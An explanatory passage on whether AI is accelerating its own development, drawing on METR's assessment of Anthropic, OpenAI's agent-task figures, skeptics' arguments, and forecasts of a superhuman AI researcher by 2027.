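Whether civilisation is "self-improving" depends mainly on how the term is defined. Yudkowsky grants that it is if any positive feedback loop counts, and that criterion is just the existence test. Whether intelligence belongs to the clerk or to the numerals is also largely a matter of definition, since both sides agree about what the clerk can do. The dispute about linear progress is partly about definitions too, because a count of major discoveries and a measure of world output can follow different curves over the same century.

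The factual disagreements are about how much research speeds up with more or faster researchers, how quickly ideas become harder to find, how long experiments have to take, which tasks still need people, and how fast developers copy one another. AI companies could measure all of these. Economic growth trends cannot replace these measurements, because steady past growth is compatible with both columns of the table.

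The feedback loop is old in form. In Kremer's model, better technology supports a larger population, which includes more inventors, who improve technology further. The demographic transition broke the link from technology to the number of inventors, and AI systems that do research would restore it. Chollet and Chiang expect the loop to continue at its past pace, but it could run faster because copying a program takes far less time than raising and educating a child.

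Neither Kremer's model nor Jones's includes Yudkowsky's more radical claim that a better thinker can achieve what no number of ordinary ones could. A developer could test a modest version of this claim by giving an older and a newer AI system the same research problem, computing power and time. The newer system should make little more progress than the older one if Chollet is right that brains were never the bottleneck, and much more if Yudkowsky is right. In the latter case, the gap should also widen when each system can use its own improvements in the next round.

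## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their research AI does and how fast their models improve. These figures are direct evidence on questions that earlier writers could answer only by analogy with chips, chimpanzees or board games. Some of the companies' leaders had already said that the singularity was here.

### Altman, Musk and Hassabis on the singularity

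Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collects several statements from 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk had been making the same claim since January. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said people were standing in the "foothills of the singularity".

They did not all mean the same thing. Musk's reason was that AI is already superhuman at many things, but superhuman skill does not imply self-improvement. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and cannot improve itself. Hassabis's image puts the steep part of the climb in the future. Altman added that he had been waiting for this his whole life, which explains his excitement more than what he meant by the word. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the word and prefers "the AI exponential". Taken literally,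 that is a weaker claim, because exponential growth has a constant doubling time.

Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. It reports that no company has yet reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps build stronger successors with minimal human guidance. People still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers. All four men run or founded companies whose value depends on what people expect of AI, so their statements are weak evidence without measurements to support them.

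### Two years of progress in one

The most detailed measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and accepts no payment from the companies whose models it tests. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and what might stop it. Its staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

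The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the central finding that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Drawing on other evidence as well, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, which would mean that progress that used to take Anthropic a year now takes about nine months or four months, respectively.

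An index of this kind has no natural unit. If its points are logarithmic, like chess ratings, then gaining twice as many points a year means twice the growth rate. Otherwise, the index may rise twice as fast without what it measures improving twice as fast.

METR gives two reasons why its figure may be too high, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The figure could also be too low if AI is taking over more research tasks and speeding up progress.

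Much of the acceleration shows up only in models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump, after which progress continued at its old rate. METR also had scores for three newer models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's estimate, published with Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and including the newer models raised it to 1.9.

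Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR submitted a roughly 100-page report, and Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

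Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, but its team had not started out expecting a substantial acceleration, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress in AI has depended heavily on growing computing power.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Computing power is an obvious alternative explanation, because more of it usually makes models better. But the computing power that companies use for training was already growing before October 2025. Growth at the same rate would help explain why progress continued, but only faster growth would explain why it sped up. METR had Anthropic's figures for training in each area of its work and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration.

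The remaining possible causes are better ideas from people, larger teams, better data and help from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved in an early version of Mythos and credited the gains behind it to human research.

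A trend can steepen without any feedback from AI when people discover a better method, as they did with reasoning models. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer, and they improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability at about the time reasoning models appeared, but not on the fourth. METR's baseline already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival cannot easily explain a further doubling after October 2025, but another discovery of that kind could.

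In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. It had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier survey in May, objecting to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and noting that its own earlier research had shown how badly calibrated people's answers to such surveys can be (METR, 2026).

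The amount of code people produce is a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies each researcher's total output at least doubled under all the standard economic models he tried. He assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025 and no wordier, which is doubtful if AI systems write longer programs for the same job. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

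These numbers are easier to reconcile if extra research effort brings less than proportional progress. Suppose, in Jones's model, that doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much effort. AI would then have to raise research effort about 2.9-fold to make progress 1.7 times as fast. A true 12-fold gain in effort would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, above METR's range. Either Anthropic's employees overestimate the help they get, or extra effort adds even less to progress than in this example.

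### What AI agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures measure who does the work more than the pace of progress. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the work its researchers give to coding agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. In March, agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46% without help. Their success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

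The results varied greatly by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of task | Share that agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
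| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of the improvement may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate. The figures overstate the agents' improvement if researchers learned to give them easier tasks, and understate it if researchers began delegating harder ones.

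OpenAI asked 101 employees what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. Someone who would rather have six colleagues with agents than ten without must think that agents make each person at least 1.7 times as productive. The choice was hypothetical, but it made employees weigh the agents against something they need, and the implied gain is much smaller than Anthropic's 12-fold figure.

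The amount of work that agents do has risen far faster than any measure of results. OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of half an eight-hour workday per researcher each day in May and 5.7 workdays in October, an 11-fold increase. But on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT. That is only 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

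The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different versions of the index and overlapping periods. Most of OpenAI's period also came before the surge in agent use, so a recent speed-up would hardly affect the average. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that more research activity does not by itself show that science is progressing faster. OpenAI's data are compatible with either a strong feedback loop that has just begun or a lot of activity that contributes little to progress.

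### Short tasks and expensive gains

The writer Ramez Naam argued in September that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. His reasons, as the economist Noah Smith summarises them in his newsletter, Noahpinion, were that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the one before, and that further progress would need exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's report has since weakened that last point, at least for one company.

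Naam returned to the subject in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. Forecasters often use METR's "time horizon", which is the human working time needed for tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate. If the trend on test problems continued, AI would soon complete projects that take people years. Naam finds that the horizon for real work at the two companies is much shorter. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

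He blames how researchers choose test problems. A computer must be able to mark the answer, which rules out much of the untidy work that people do. One of METR's own studies supports him. In March, METR's *Notes* reported that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed an automatic test.

Unreliable agents can still speed up research if people catch their mistakes. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and checking the agent's work takes half an hour. The researcher spends half an hour checking every task and three more hours redoing each of the 54% that fail, for an average of about 2.1 hours per task. That makes the researcher 1.4 times as fast. If the agent never failed but people still checked all its work, the researcher would be six times as fast. Naam's evidence therefore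 counts more against forecasts of AI that works alone for months than against METR's estimate that AI assistance has helped to double Anthropic's pace.

Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Suppose each point on a capability index costs 10% more than the one before. A company that gains 14 points a year would then have to spend 3.8 times as much each year as it did the year before. To gain 28 points a year, it would have to spend over 14 times as much. No company can raise its budget at that rate for long, so the extra research would have to come from AI that keeps getting cheaper or better.

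Garicano and Imas also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. One could still happen if the supply of AI researchers grows fast enough to make up for the difficulty, as it would with the chip figures in Jones's model.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to win that race. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI could not add reliably in 2023 but was solving some of the hardest open problems three years later. In both fields, a machine can check many answers, so an AI system can practise thousands of times. He adds that today's systems work at about ten times human speed and don't stop for nights or weekends, so an automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a person.

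Patel's comparison holds for some AI research but not all of it. A program can quickly measure whether a change makes training faster, but testing whether the same change works in a very large model takes much longer and uses computers that other experiments need. It is also hard for a machine to grade the choice of which question to study. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects tasks that are hard to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and that computing power could become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and is not confident in this conclusion.

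### Forecasts of a superhuman researcher in 2027

METR's report strongly affected published forecasts. In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had moved its predicted dates only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human team without AI.

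They also see a 35–65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They calculate from METR's figures that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%.

They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive.

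| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each further index point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the August model again, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

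The methods aren't independent, even though their dates look consistent. Most of them depend on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so an error in either would move several dates together. The second method relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. The last method uses a model that had just failed badly, for reasons Lifland and colleagues could not establish. When they added the assumption that AI was making progress 1.2 times as fast in May, the model gave later dates.

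Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under even, and thinks some people are overreacting to one report. Paul Christiano, who defended continuous acceleration in the debate about ancient growth, expects very rapid progress soon and has called for a pause.

### Has any of this reached the economy?

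National statistics showed no clear speed-up in July 2026, when Stanford's tracker rated both output growth and productivity growth as neutral. AI could speed up research for some time before the economy responds. Axios notes that companies first have to redesign how they work, and workers have to decide when to trust systems that change faster than institutions can evaluate them.

Revenue growth, by contrast, has accelerated. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. AI revenue has thus doubled in well under a year, while computing's share of the US capital stock took about 12 years to double.

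The rising growth rate of revenue is less impressive than it looks, because much of the increase comes from adding two companies' revenues together. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with 10 units of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with one unit and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays constant. Hanson's growth modes combine in the same way.

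Even steady growth at such rates would soon affect the whole economy. If an industry produces 0.1% of world output and triples in value each year, it adds about 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 1.8 in the third. The actual contribution would be smaller, because customers would otherwise have spent some of that money on other things. The lack of a visible effect in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about 2029, just as the lack of one in the first decades after printing was weak evidence about what came later.

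Smith doubts that economic growth will follow AI's abilities so smoothly. Businesses usually adopt a technology for a particular use once it is good enough, and productivity in that use jumps, then levels off. He cites research that found this pattern with electric power and computer-controlled machines. An explosion in AI research could then reach the economy as many separate bursts, some delayed by years.

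He also asks whether the debate about an explosion is useful. AI is already improving so fast that he expects it to be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, with or without an explosion. If an explosion begins at some threshold, halving the pace of progress would only delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. His argument is mainly about policy. Whether a few years' delay is worthwhile depends on what people could do with the time. The argument matters less for dating the explosion, because two equally fast rises can have different causes.

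### The three tests in late 2026

AI has already helped to develop AI. OpenAI's researchers used the company's coding assistant, Codex, to help build GPT-6 Astra, and then used it again on the next version. But people were already using compilers and chip-design software to build better computers and software decades ago, so the Codex example cannot show that anything new has started.

AI fails the autonomy test, though by a shrinking margin. Anthropic rates its research tasks on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude was leading 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached full autonomy in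 any area that Anthropic measured.

An agent also has to combine short tasks into projects. If it has a 46% chance of completing each step, its chance of completing five in a row without help is about 2%. It could do better by noticing and fixing its own mistakes, but OpenAI's researchers report that seemingly finished work often needs substantial correction.

People also still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some researchers who worked on the initial training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

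In May, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In November, METR found that this was probably happening, mostly through AI that assists people.

Anthropic's progress nearly passes the acceleration test. For a year, its models have improved about twice as fast as before. AI is probably the main cause now, though it may not have been at first. A year is too short to show that the higher rate will last.

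Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that Anthropic seems to have crossed it already, based on her reading of the policy and METR's report. McCandlish said in his 5 November statement that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy. Boston 25 News reports in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR said Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration.

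A single doubling of the growth rate would pass the test if it lasted, but superexponential growth requires the rate to keep rising. If AI made Anthropic's progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November, the speedup from AI more than tripled in six months, from 20% to 70%. That would be the clearest sign so far of a self-reinforcing loop, but Lifland and colleagues assumed the May figure for their model, and two points are too few to show the shape of the curve.
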